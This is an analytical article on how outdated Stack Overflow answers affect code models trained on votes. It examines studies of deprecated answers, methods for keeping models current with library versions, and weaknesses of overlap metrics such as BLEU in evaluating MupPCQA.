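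Some answers recommend a method that was already old when they were posted. Zhang and colleagues describe one that suggested a Microsoft component called `SoapFormatter`. Three minutes later, a commenter pointed out that it was obsolete and recommended `BinaryFormatter`. Microsoft has since dropped `BinaryFormatter` as a security risk, so the correction is now out of date too.

### Two test cases

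The accepted answer in the running example calls `urllib.urlopen`. The MupPCQA paper describes this function as deprecated in Python 3, but according to the *urllib* page of the Python documentation, Python 3 removed it. Calling it there stops the program with an error, whereas a deprecated function would still fetch the web page. The Python 3 answer uses `urllib.request.urlopen`, which according to the same page corresponds to a different Python 2 function, `urllib2.urlopen`. The page also recommends the Requests package, so the answer that suggests it has official support despite having only 12 votes.

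Zhang and colleagues classify the Rails answer in the table as legacy because people with earlier versions can still use it. By that standard the Python 2 answer is legacy too, even though it is useless to anyone on Python 3. The label therefore has to specify which system the answer is outdated for.

The Python 2 answer, as printed in the paper, was also never correct, because its first line, `from urllib`, is an incomplete statement in every version of Python. The line is presumably a typo for `import urllib`.

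The second test case comes from the MupPCQA paper, which compares its model with Code Llama, the model it started from. The question asks for a scheduler like cron, a standard tool that runs jobs at set times. Code Llama's response combined `sched`, which comes with Python, and croniter, a separate library. MupPCQA's response used APScheduler, also a separate library. Yang and colleagues marked `sched` as outdated because it is "no longer as commonly used", but gave no figures for its use.

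As of September 2026, the Python documentation's page on `sched` had no deprecation notice, and its maintainers have revised the text since 2024. The module is also not on the documentation's list of features due for removal. Python has an official category, *Superseded Modules*, for modules that still work but have a better replacement. One example is `getopt`, which reads the options a user types when starting a program and has a more general alternative. Nothing on the `sched` page puts it in that category.

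APScheduler may still be the better recommendation because it has built-in support for repeating jobs, which someone who wants a tool like cron usually wants. The `sched` module runs an event once, at a chosen time or after a delay. APScheduler would have been the better fit even if both libraries had come out on the same day, so the example is about suitability and perhaps popularity.

### Changed facts and changed preferences

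When Python 3 removed `urllib.urlopen`, a fact changed, because code that used to run stopped running. If programmers have moved from `sched` to APScheduler, their preferences have changed, because both still run. A developer can check for the first kind of change by running the code, but checking for the second requires evidence about what users want.

Old votes mix the two. Suppose 100 people vote on an old and a new answer, and 80 choose the old one. Ten years later another 100 people vote, and only 20 choose the old one. The totals are now tied at 100 each, and at least two histories could have produced them:

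- Each answer runs on only one version of the software, everybody votes for the one that runs for them, and the share of users on the old version has fallen from 80% to 20%.
- Both answers run for everybody, and the new one has become more popular.

The dates of the votes show that preference has shifted from the old answer to the new one, but not whether some users still need the old one. In one possible history, a fifth of users still do, and the new answer would give them an error. In the other, the new answer would not break anyone's code. Giving recent votes more weight ranks the new answer first in both cases, which fails the remaining users of the old version in the first.

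### What happens after someone complains

Zhang and colleagues looked for outdated answers in a copy of Stack Overflow's data from August 2017. They searched for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". To avoid discussions about obsolete software in general, they dropped any case in which the same word appeared in the question or one of its answers. This left 52,177 answer threads, each with an answer and its comments.

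The researchers then checked a random sample of 669 search results and found 167 false positives, so the search was right 75% of the time. In some false positives the keyword referred to something else, and in others the commenter was only asking or guessing. The researchers replaced them with other randomly chosen results until they had 669 outdated answers to read in detail.

| Finding | Result | Based on |
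|---|---|---|
| Complaint came within a day of posting | 58.4% | All 52,177 |
| Answer was the accepted one | 44.1% | All 52,177 |
| Asker moved the acceptance mark afterwards | No cases found | All 52,177 |
| Somebody edited the answer afterwards, for any reason | 27.4% | All 52,177 |
| Somebody updated the outdated part | 20.5% | 669 read in detail |
| Somebody added a new answer to replace it | 6.3% | 669 read in detail |
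| Answer was legacy, not invalid | 63.8% | 669 read in detail |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first figure that more than half of the answers were probably already obsolete when posted. But that figure includes the false alarms, so the true share could range from about 45%, if all of them came within a day, to about 78%, if none did. The data also stop in 2017, so they exclude later complaints about answers that were recent at the time. Still, many answers were clearly out of date when posted, so an answer's age is a poor guide to whether it is outdated.

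Stack Overflow had about 15 million questions and 23 million answers at the time. If 60% of questions had an accepted answer, as Stack Exchange's earlier counts suggest, then about 39% of all answers were accepted. Accepted answers were therefore only slightly overrepresented among the complaints, perhaps because more people read them. They seem no less likely to be outdated than other answers, and not much more likely.

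Surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues found no asker who had moved the acceptance mark, though the site allows it and an asker on the TeX site did so. They may have missed some cases, since they relied on the answers' historical records but don't describe what those records contain. Even so, moves must have been rare, so an acceptance mark usually records what the asker thought at one moment, often years ago.

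Repairs were rare and slow, taking 118 days on average in the sample. People who had never posted on the page before made the largest share of the complaints, 38%, so the site depended heavily on passing readers to notice problems. The person who wrote the answer made 24%, and the asker made 21%.

Changes to third-party libraries caused 31.7% of the cases of outdated answers, and changes to programming languages caused 30.9%. Most of the rest involved outdated tools or old references, such as dead links. In 44.8% of the cases, a comment contained a solution. MupPCQA's data leave out comments, so a model trained on that data would learn the outdated answer without the correction.

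### What complaints leave out

This sample includes an answer only if someone commented on the problem using one of the four expressions. A comment such as "this fails in Python 3" would not count. The study therefore provides evidence about what happens after a complaint, but not about how many answers are outdated.

Answers tagged `node.js`, a system for running JavaScript on servers, had the highest rate of complaints, but users had flagged only 0.36% of them. Zhang and colleagues also looked for outdated answers without relying on complaints. They collected 21,591 answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, and found that 10,793 mentioned one that a newer RFC had replaced. Users had updated only 611 of those, or 5.7%.

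Probably fewer than half of these answers are outdated, because a new RFC often keeps most of the old rules. One of the paper's examples of an invalid answer relies on RFC 2616, which defined the web protocol HTTP. Later documents replaced it but kept the protocol largely the same, so much of the advice based on it still works. Neither 0.36% nor 50% is a usable estimate of the share of programming answers in general that are outdated.

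The complaint rates are also unreliable for comparing topics. Answers about `node.js` may be outdated more often than answers about other topics, or `node.js` users may complain more.

The filter probably understates how diligent users were, so the 20.5% and 6.3% in the table are likely to be too low, though it is hard to tell by how much. Someone who repairs an old answer often adds a note such as "this method is now deprecated", and someone who posts a replacement often explains that the old method is obsolete. The search would have dropped any case where the complaint used the same word as the note or explanation.

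Newer evidence also suggests that complaints rarely lead to edits. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) used an automatic classifier to find security-related comments on 3.1 million posts. Only 3% of those posts also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share must be higher, because about two-thirds of code edits had no description and the keyword-based classifier may have wrongly flagged many comments.

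### Findings that change with the data

Jallow and Bugiel mainly wanted to know whether research on Stack Overflow stays true as users edit old code and add new code. They reviewed 42 studies of the security of code on the site and repeated six of them with newer data. Four gave significantly different results, while the other two, both on encryption code in Java, did not.

For example, a piece of code posted in January 2013 had three flaws. In December 2018, an earlier study found that it was insecure and had never been revised. By July 2020, somebody had fixed two of the flaws.

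| Study repeated | Original result | Result with newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Python: questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| C and C++: flawed pieces of code that nobody had revised | 69% | 80.6% |
| DICOS, a tool for finding insecure code: share of its warnings that were correct | 91% | 11% |

The Python result is the most convincing because the original program gave the original figures when Jallow and Bugiel ran it on the old data. The other two are harder to interpret. For C and C++, they used a newer version of the program that detects flaws and left out a step they could not reproduce.

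Jallow and Bugiel attribute the sharp drop in DICOS's performance to changes in the code on Stack Overflow. But when they ran the published tool on the original data, it flagged 26,550 posts, more than twice the 12,458 its developers had reported. Much of the drop may therefore come from differences in the software. The two studies also had different people judge whether the warnings were correct.

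The team recommends treating Stack Overflow as data that change over time and reporting trends instead of a single snapshot. This advice also applies to the study of outdated answers. The study's data are from 2017, and Jallow and Bugiel did not repeat the study, so its percentages may no longer hold.

Edits also cause a problem for preference training because a dataset usually pairs an answer's latest text with all the votes it has ever received. If somebody replaced the Python 2 code in the accepted answer with Python 3 code, its 586 votes would count as approval of code that those voters had never seen. An edit can also spoil an answer that people liked, and the old votes would still count in its favor.

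### The shrinking supply of new answers

Stack Overflow now receives very few new questions. The July 2026 count below comes from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, and the other counts come from Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
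| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September figure is less than half a percent of the peak. The counts leave out deleted questions, and the site has had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

These figures don't cover answers or votes. The archive has about 36 million answers to 24 million questions, or 1.5 per question. At that rate, September's questions would attract about 1,450 answers, although people can also add answers to older questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* describes the engineer Ayhan Fuat Çelik's finding that votes, visits and page views had already started to fall several years ago. Votes have probably fallen less than questions, since anyone who still reads the archive and has enough reputation can vote.

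AI explains only part of the decline in the number of Stack Overflow questions, which had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, when moderators began closing more questions, and describes a much faster fall after ChatGPT's release.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that such predictions confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself. This is a fair point about the archive, most of which is still there, but it is less reassuring about software that has changed since most people stopped posting.

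The main consequence for training is that the votes increasingly reflect older judgments. The Python 3 answer could overtake the Python 2 answer because hundreds of people visited the page and voted for it. If a library changes in 2026, a corrected answer may never get enough votes to overtake the old one, however much better it is. Giving recent votes more weight won't help much when there are hardly any, because a handful of people would then decide the ranking.

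With fewer visitors, there are also fewer people to notice when an answer stops working, and those best able to fix it may be leaving fastest. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

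Programmers who ask an AI model first will mostly turn to the site when the model fails, so the questions that still arrive are probably harder or more obscure than those in the archive. A model trained only on recent votes would learn from a small and unrepresentative group of users.

The decline matters less for preferences that don't depend on the software version. Votes from 2015 may still be a good guide to whether programmers like short explanations or complete examples, even if half of the code in those answers no longer runs.

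## Keeping a model's answers up to date

Stack Overflow now gets so few new votes that a corrected answer may never overtake an outdated one. A developer who trains on the site's data therefore needs other ways to keep a model current. Some methods add text to the model's input when it answers, without changing the model. Others change what the model learns, by giving old preferences less weight or by retraining it after the software has changed.

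### Retrieving a similar solved question

MupPCQA deals with outdated answers in its last stage, which Yang and colleagues call Preference Timeliness Mitigation. ALMupQA has the same step under another name. It works as follows:

1. A retriever, a small model that turns text into vectors, converts the user's question into a vector. Questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The system compares this vector with those of past questions in its database and picks the closest one, along with its answer.
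3. It puts that question and answer in the model's input, ahead of the user's question, with an instruction to base the response on them.
4. The model writes its response.

The procedure does not search for newer answers, and Yang and colleagues describe no filter for date or software version. The closest match to a question about requesting a URL could easily be another question from the Python 2 era, with another answer that calls `urllib.urlopen`. The database also ends in August 2023. Although the retriever comes from a system for finding documentation and covers 35,763 Python functions, the model receives an old question and answer.

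Retrieval improves MupPCQA's scores. Without it, BLEU falls from 22.86 to 21.66, and the five other automatic measures fall by 1 to 4 points. But these measures compare a response with a reference text from the site, so they would also improve if retrieval helped the model reproduce an outdated answer. Testing whether retrieval makes answers more current would require running the code or counting outdated functions.

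Yang and colleagues also gave the other models in their comparison one similar solved question as an example. BLEU scores rose for all five open models and GPT-4 but fell slightly for the other four closed models, which suggests that a single example can distract a model.

In one case in the paper's appendix, a programmer on Python 2.6 wanted to silence a security warning. The warning came from a copy of the library urllib3 bundled inside Requests, and the programmer had already tried `urllib3.disable_warnings()` without success. MupPCQA recommended the same command both with and without retrieval. ChatGPT suggested turning off the warning in the bundled copy, which was probably the right fix. The programmer needed an answer that suited an old installation, so a preference for newer code would not have helped.

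### Discounting old votes and comparisons

A developer can keep all the old votes but count recent ones more. The usual method gives each vote a weight that halves over a fixed period, called the half-life:

$$w = 2^{-a/h},$$

where $a$ is the vote's age and $h$ is the half-life. Suppose an old answer has received 40 votes a year for ten years, including this year, and a new answer has received 100 votes this year.

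| Half-life | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 400 | 100 |
| Two years | 132 | 100 |
| One year | 80 | 100 |

The new answer moves ahead only if the half-life is shorter than about 16 months. The votes don't determine the right half-life, so which answer ranks higher depends on the half-life the developer chooses.

Stack Overflow's "Trending" sort gives recent votes more weight, but the default sort still uses total votes. SeAdpra discounts the votes on older answers before it compares answers by popularity. Its ablation removed popularity altogether, so the effect of the age discount alone is unknown. A discount based on an answer's age is cruder than one based on the date of each vote. If 100 people upvote an eight-year-old answer this month, their votes are current evidence that it still works, but a discount based on the answer's age would discard most of that evidence.

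Non-stationary DPO, a version of DPO for preferences that change over time, applies the same idea to comparisons. It assumes that an answer's score can drift, and it multiplies the loss on each comparison by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i}\,\log\sigma\big(s(y_{w,i}) - s(y_{l,i})\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the date of comparison $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the share of voters who chose an old answer over a new one fell from 80% to 20% in ten years. Ordinary DPO treats the two answers as equally popular. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per year, each ten-year-old comparison has about a thousandth the weight of a new one, so the model learns that 20% prefer the old answer.

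Discounting older votes suits gradual changes in taste better than changes in software. When a library removes a function, answers that use it stop working on the new version at once, but a discount reduces their votes slowly. Suppose an answer gets 800 votes in the year before its function is removed and none afterwards, and a corrected answer then gets 50 votes a year. If votes lose half their weight each year, the broken answer still leads by 400 to 50 after one year and by 100 to 88 after three. The corrected answer takes the lead only in the fourth year, whereas running the code on the new version would reveal the problem on the first day.

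Old answers can still be correct. An explanation of why 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal exactly 0.3 on a computer is as good now as it was in 2010. If people have stopped voting on the page, discounting older votes could let a weaker explanation with a few recent votes overtake it. A half-life that suits a fast-changing web framework is therefore far too short for questions about arithmetic or algorithms. Recent answers aren't necessarily current either, since many are already outdated when somebody posts them.

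### Supplying current documentation

Documentation describes directly what the software does, whereas votes are only indirect evidence of it. When a user asks a question, a system can look up the relevant pages and add them to the model's input. The developer then has to keep the documentation current, which is usually much easier than keeping the model current.

The model still has to follow the documentation when it conflicts with what it learned in training. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* with 270 changes to Python libraries made after December 2023. The training data of most of the tested models had ended by then. They asked 11 models to write an example of each changed function. One version of the prompt contained only a short note about the change, such as that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and programmers should use `numpy.histogram`.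 Another added the full documentation.

With only the note, the models adopted the change at least partly in 74.6% of cases. The code ran in 42.6% of those cases, so the models both adopted the change and produced working code in only about a third of all cases. Adding the documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Prompting the model to reason first, or to check its code against the documentation afterwards, improved this share by about 11 points, and most of the gain came from the checking.

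Outdated knowledge explains only some of the failures. When a model didn't adopt a change, it used the old function in 16% of cases and left out the required function in 42%. When it did adopt the change but the code failed, the most common reason was a wrong parameter, which the documentation should have prevented. The models included Code Llama and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, so current models probably follow documentation better.

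A program can also correct a model's output afterwards. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, REPLACEAPI, which keeps a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. When the model writes a function on the list, the program deletes it and everything after it, inserts the replacement and has the model continue from there. This works well when only the function's name has changed, but it is less reliable when the new function takes different arguments. Users also have to wait while the program checks the whole response.

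### How well 2026 models write for a stated version

Documentation helps only if it describes the version the user has. The simplest way to tell the model which version that is would be to state it in the prompt, but models have long been bad at using this information. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored over 50 points lower on VersiCode, which covers 2,207 versions of 300 libraries, than on standard coding tests. GPT-4o reached only 39.9% with ten attempts per problem on GitChameleon, a set of 116 Python problems that each specify a library version. Ashik and colleagues cite scores of 48% to 51% for the best models on GitChameleon's 2025 successor.

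Newer models do much better. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). They separated functions that stayed the same in every version from those that were added, changed or removed. The models had to fill in missing function calls, name a function from its description, and recall its parameters. The table gives average scores for the best model in each family, plus GPT-5.5.

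| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Every model did worse on functions that had changed, and the gap was widest for the newest library versions. Larger models scored higher, but their scores declined across versions in much the same way. The models had no tools and could not reason before answering. When the researchers let three of them reason about PyTorch, scores rose but the gap grew at the same rate.

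Adding the version to the prompt did not improve the models' choice of function, but adding a description of what the function does improved it by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely insensitive to versions. That conclusion may be too strong, because about 85% of the functions in this task never changed, so the version makes no difference for them. The description mainly indicated which function the programmer wanted, so the gain from adding it doesn't quite show that documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

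The study found better evidence that models confuse versions when it asked them to list a function's parameters from memory. Generally, between 6% and 14% of the parameters they gave belonged to a different version of the same function. Such errors are hard for a coding agent to avoid, even if it can look things up. If the model hasn't detected that a function has changed, nothing prompts it to check, and the old call may still run.

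In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) ran code that models wrote for Qiskit, a Python library for quantum computing. They gave 17 models 50 tasks, named one of three Qiskit versions in each prompt, and collected three programs for each combination of model, task and version. The table shows how often the programs passed on the version named in the prompt.

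| Model | Version 0.43 (2023) | Version 1.3 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 65% | 36% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Kimi K2 | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2% | 7% |

Almost every model did worst on the middle version, 1.3. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that this version is hard because it mixes old and new ways of doing things, but their scoring probably explains much of the result. They counted a working program as a failure if it gave a deprecation warning, and version 1.3 can give many of these warnings because it still supports many features that version 2.0 removed. Across all the versions they ran its code on, 59% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures were deprecation warnings.

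When GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, 25% of the programs it wrote for version 1.3 passed on that version, but 69% passed on version 2.0. The programs that passed only on version 2.0 cannot have depended on features it had removed. Either they used features newer than version 1.3, or they worked on version 1.3 but failed because they triggered warnings. A warning makes code legacy at most, not invalid, and someone who needed a working program on version 1.3 might have been satisfied with it.

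Scores on other tests also depend on whether deprecated functions count. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the baseline model solved 22% of the tasks when only current functions counted, and 30% of the same tasks when deprecated ones counted as well.

Rasyidi and Faiz also tested whether models could use documentation to repair programs that worked on the version in the prompt but failed on a newer one. They gave each model the failing program, the error message and a summary of what had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 repaired every program they tried to move to version 2.0, but only 12% and 1%, respectively, of those they tried to move to version 1.3. A summary of changes is probably most useful when a feature has disappeared and has one clear replacement. The models had only one attempt at each repair, whereas a coding agent would normally run the program again and keep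 trying.

The Qiskit tests check that a program runs and returns a result of the right kind, not that the quantum circuit is correct, so the true success rates may be lower. Both studies predate the newest models, which may do better.

### Changing what the model knows

Further training can put new facts into the model itself, so it doesn't need documentation for every question. But training on a few hundred functions may also change how the model handles everything else.

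One approach is to make the model forget outdated functions. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, found that forgetting is not enough. They used 145 deprecated functions from eight Python libraries and trained four small models to avoid them. Their own method, CURE, adds a comparison between the old code and a corrected version:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda \log\sigma\big(\bar\ell(y_{\text{new}}) - \bar\ell(y_{\text{old}})\big).$$

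Here $\bar\ell(y)$ is the average log probability of the tokens in $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The second part of the loss is a form of preference training, close to DPO but without the starting model as a reference. The preferences come from a list of changes to the software, so nobody has to wait for votes. The table shows the output of StarCoder2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the code used for forgetting.

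| Training | Old function | Correct replacement | Some other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| Forgetting only | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| CURE | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

Forgetting alone mostly replaced one wrong function with another. CURE did much better but still missed the intended replacement almost half the time. Its advantage was smaller on code the models had not seen in training. All four models also became slightly worse at general programming: their first-attempt success rate on a standard test fell by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

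Model editing is meant to limit such side effects by changing only the parameters that matter for one fact. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three small models, using cases such as PyTorch's replacement of `torch.svd` with `torch.linalg.svd`. AdaLoRA taught the models the new functions best, but it also changed their responses to unrelated code. The researchers then edited only the layers that mattered for the particular function, leaving alone those that mattered for every function. This preserved 46% to 79% more of the unrelated behaviour, in relative terms, and taught the new functions about as well.

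A developer can also train a model to use information about changes, instead of teaching it each change. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, built about 2,000 examples that each contain old code, a description of an update and the corrected code. The model sees the old code and the description, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing something close to the corrected code. If $S$ is the similarity between the two texts, from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is

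$$R = \begin{cases}3.5\,S - 1.5 & \text{if the syntax is valid}\\ -2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward doesn't involve running the code. Wu and colleagues argue that passing tests is the wrong measure because the aim is to move code to a new version rather than write correct code from scratch. Tests could also reward a model that had changed nothing, since a deprecated function still runs.

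The trained models were tested on CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 programming tasks built around changes to 54 Python functions. The changes are invented, so no model can have learned them in advance. Each prompt describes the relevant change. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Training | Tasks with changed functions | General programming test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
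| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| ReCode | 78.7% | 81.7% |

ReCode improved the model's use of new information by 11 points and did little harm to its general ability. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples gained only 2 points and did far more damage. The ReCode model did better than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training, which solved 75.7% of the tasks. With ReCode, a new library release doesn't necessarily require new training, because the prompt supplies the facts.

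### Training by running the code

Reinforcement learning can also use the software itself to score a model's answers. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to use 12 Python libraries that were largely unfamiliar to it. For each task, the model writes 16 programs, and the system runs them. A program that doesn't parse scores 0, one that crashes scores 0.3, one that returns the right type of result scores 0.7, and one that passes all the tests scores 1. Training then makes the model more likely to write the programs that scored above the average of the 16.

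Most of a model's early attempts to use an unfamiliar library fail, so it has little to learn from. Kadam's method therefore searches the library's source code for functions whose outputs can be used as inputs to others. The model practises single functions first, then short chains of them, and finally whole programs. Each chain it has learned to use reliably becomes a single choice in later training.

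| Method | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| No help | 28.5% |
| Retrieval from the library's source code | 41.3% |
| Retrieval from documentation | 44.8% |
| Reinforcement learning by running code | 52.7% |
| ReCode | 55.1% |
| Option-GRPO | 61.4% |

Retrieval from documentation, without any training, achieved about half of Option-GRPO's gain. Adding retrieval to the trained model improved its score by a further 2.3 points. Running the code was not enough by itself to beat ReCode, so the way Option-GRPO structures training seems to matter as much as the reward.

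The main drawback is the computing time. Training took 636 hours on high-end graphics processors for each library, and a major new release might require some of it again. That could be worthwhile for a company's internal library, which public models have never seen, but it makes less sense for popular libraries. Of the 12 libraries tested, Kadam counted only 3 as unfamiliar to GPT-5.5 and 2 as unfamiliar to Claude Opus 4.8. On the two unfamiliar to both, the trained model scored about 5 points higher than the better of those models, even though both worked from retrieved source code.

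Learning an unfamiliar library also differs from replacing outdated knowledge, because the model has little existing knowledge to override. A program that runs can still be wrong. Kadam's system generated its own tests from the types of data that each function accepts and returns. For complete programs, the test results agreed with whether the program produced the expected output only 77% of the time. Option-GRPO solved 51.8% of 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials and documentation under a strict check of the output, compared with 43.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning by running code.

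### When an outdated answer is right for somebody

All these methods need a definition of "up to date", and the newest version of a library is often the wrong one. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which public software projects list the libraries they need. Many projects specified versions well behind the latest release, and a substantial share of the PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy versions were several years old. Some of these projects are probably inactive, so the figures may overstate how much old software people still work on. Even so, a model that can no longer write code for old versions would fail many users.

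Where the disagreement between users comes from their software, the solution is to include the version, $v$, in the preference model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, v) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

In the running example, this removes the conflict between the asker and the voters without a personalised model, because each side's favourite answer is for a different version of Python.

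Knowing which version a user has installed doesn't settle matters of taste, such as whether to install `requests`. Whether to use a deprecated function depends only partly on the version. Someone fixing a script that will run for another month can reasonably keep using it, while someone starting a large project should avoid it. Both may have the same version installed, so the model would also need to know what each plans to do.

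Votes rarely record which version the user had, but the code around a question often shows it. In the study by Tran and colleagues, untrained models used deprecated functions in 23% to 63% of cases when the surrounding code was mostly old, and in only 5% to 11% when it was up to date. The researchers had deliberately added some old-function cases to the first group, which widens the gap. Still, the models seem to have detected the code's age and continued in the same style. This is a fault when a programmer is trying to modernise the code, but someone maintaining an old system wants it.

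A developer could also specify a software version in each training question and run the model's code on that version before giving a reward. The model would then learn to write `urllib.urlopen` for Python 2 and `urllib.request.urlopen` for Python 3, instead of learning that one of them is always wrong. When neither the user nor the surrounding code indicates a version, the model can ask, or give the current code and mention which older versions need different code.

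## How success is measured and what the results show

Yang and colleagues designed ALMupQA and MupPCQA to give answers that suit users and work with current software. Their experiments mostly measure how closely a response resembles an answer from Stack Overflow, so a response can score well even if its code doesn't run.

### Overlap with a reference answer

BLEU, the measure that Yang and colleagues put first, comes from machine translation. It counts the runs of one to four tokens that a response shares with a reference text:

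$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-token runs that also appear in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty that falls below 1 when the response is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is the Python 3 answer about requesting a URL. The table shows how the code from the other two answers scores against it, with the typo in the Python 2 code corrected and the web address counted as one token.

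| Code | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU | Works on Python 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python 2 answer | 9/10 | 5/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 30 | no |
| `requests` answer | 7/10 | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 | yes, once installed |

The failing code scores higher because it shares more wording with the reference. Longer texts rarely score zero, but the bias remains. ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences, and CHRF, which counts shared runs of characters, have the same weakness.

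BERTScore gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and the measure pairs each token in the response with the most similar token in the reference:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i \in y}\;\max_{j \in y^*}\;\cos(h_i, h_j),$$

where $y$ is the response, $y^*$ is the reference and $h$ is a token's vector. This is the precision. Recall does the same starting from the reference, and an F-score combines the two. CodeBERTScore uses a model trained on code.

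These measures score paraphrases more fairly, but they probably treat `urllib.urlopen` and `urllib.request.urlopen` as near-equivalents because programmers use them in the same way, even though only the second works in Python 3. BERTScore also varies little between good and bad models. CodeT5+ had the lowest BLEU in the MupPCQA comparison, at 3.86, but its BERTScore was 76, compared with 79 for the best of the other untrained models.

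Neither the ALMupQA paper nor the MupPCQA paper specifies whether the reference is the accepted answer or the most popular one. If it is the accepted answer, a model that recommended `urllib.urlopen` in the running example would get full marks.

### MupPCQA's main results

Yang and colleagues started with 757,702 pairs of questions and answers, mostly about Python. They collected the answers available up to August 2023, then removed questions with very short titles, answers without code and questions with fewer than two answers. This left 270,716 items, which they used with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. They compared the resulting model with 12 others, including the original Code Llama.

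| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore, precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B (the base model) | 11.86 | 70.10 | 46.46 |
| Code Llama 13B | 13.56 | 78.13 | 51.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.29 | 78.90 | 52.10 |
| GPT-4 | 13.04 | 78.23 | 57.84 |
| MupPCQA | 22.86 | 84.14 | 65.12 |

MupPCQA had the best score on all six measures in the paper. Part of this lead comes from fine-tuning on the site's answers, which Yang and colleagues didn't do with any of the other models. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns their usual length, layout and phrasing, which raises its score on every overlap measure even if its code is no better. GPT-4's BLEU score was lower than those of GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 13B, which suggests that BLEU depended more on style here than on programming ability.

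The comparison also favours MupPCQA because its figures come from the full method, which gives the model a retrieved question and answer, although the paper labels these results zero-shot, meaning that the models see no example answers. Without retrieval, MupPCQA's BLEU is 21.66. In a second comparison the other models also received an example, but Code Llama was not included. MupPCQA's lead over the base model is too large for one example to explain, but the papers don't compare the two under the same conditions.

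The abstract reports gains over the base model of nearly 11% in BLEU, 20% in BERTScore and 17.5% in CodeBERTScore, but these percentages are not all of the same kind.

| Measure | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 11.00 | 93% | nearly 11% |
| BERTScore | 14.04 | 20% | 20% |
| CodeBERTScore, precision and recall | 18.66 | 40% | 17.5% |
| CodeBERTScore, F-score | 16.48 | 35% | 17.5% |

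The BERTScore figure is a relative gain, while the other two are in points. (The 17.5% is roughly the average of 18.66 and 16.48.) The BLEU gain is much larger than the BERTScore gain in relative terms, but slightly smaller in points. The BERTScore gain also depends on the base model's surprisingly low score of 70.10, which is almost six points below the next lowest in the comparison. MupPCQA's BERTScore is only 6.01 points higher than Code Llama 13B's.

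### Ablations and repeated figures

Yang and colleagues removed parts of MupPCQA to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | BLEU | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore, precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.86 | 84.14 | 65.12 |
| Without the first fine-tuning stage | 21.30 | 76.15 | 59.76 |
| Without preference integration | 14.62 | 80.41 | 55.72 |
| Without the bias score | 22.16 | 83.34 | 64.72 |
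| Without the vote score | 21.01 | 78.06 | 53.79 |
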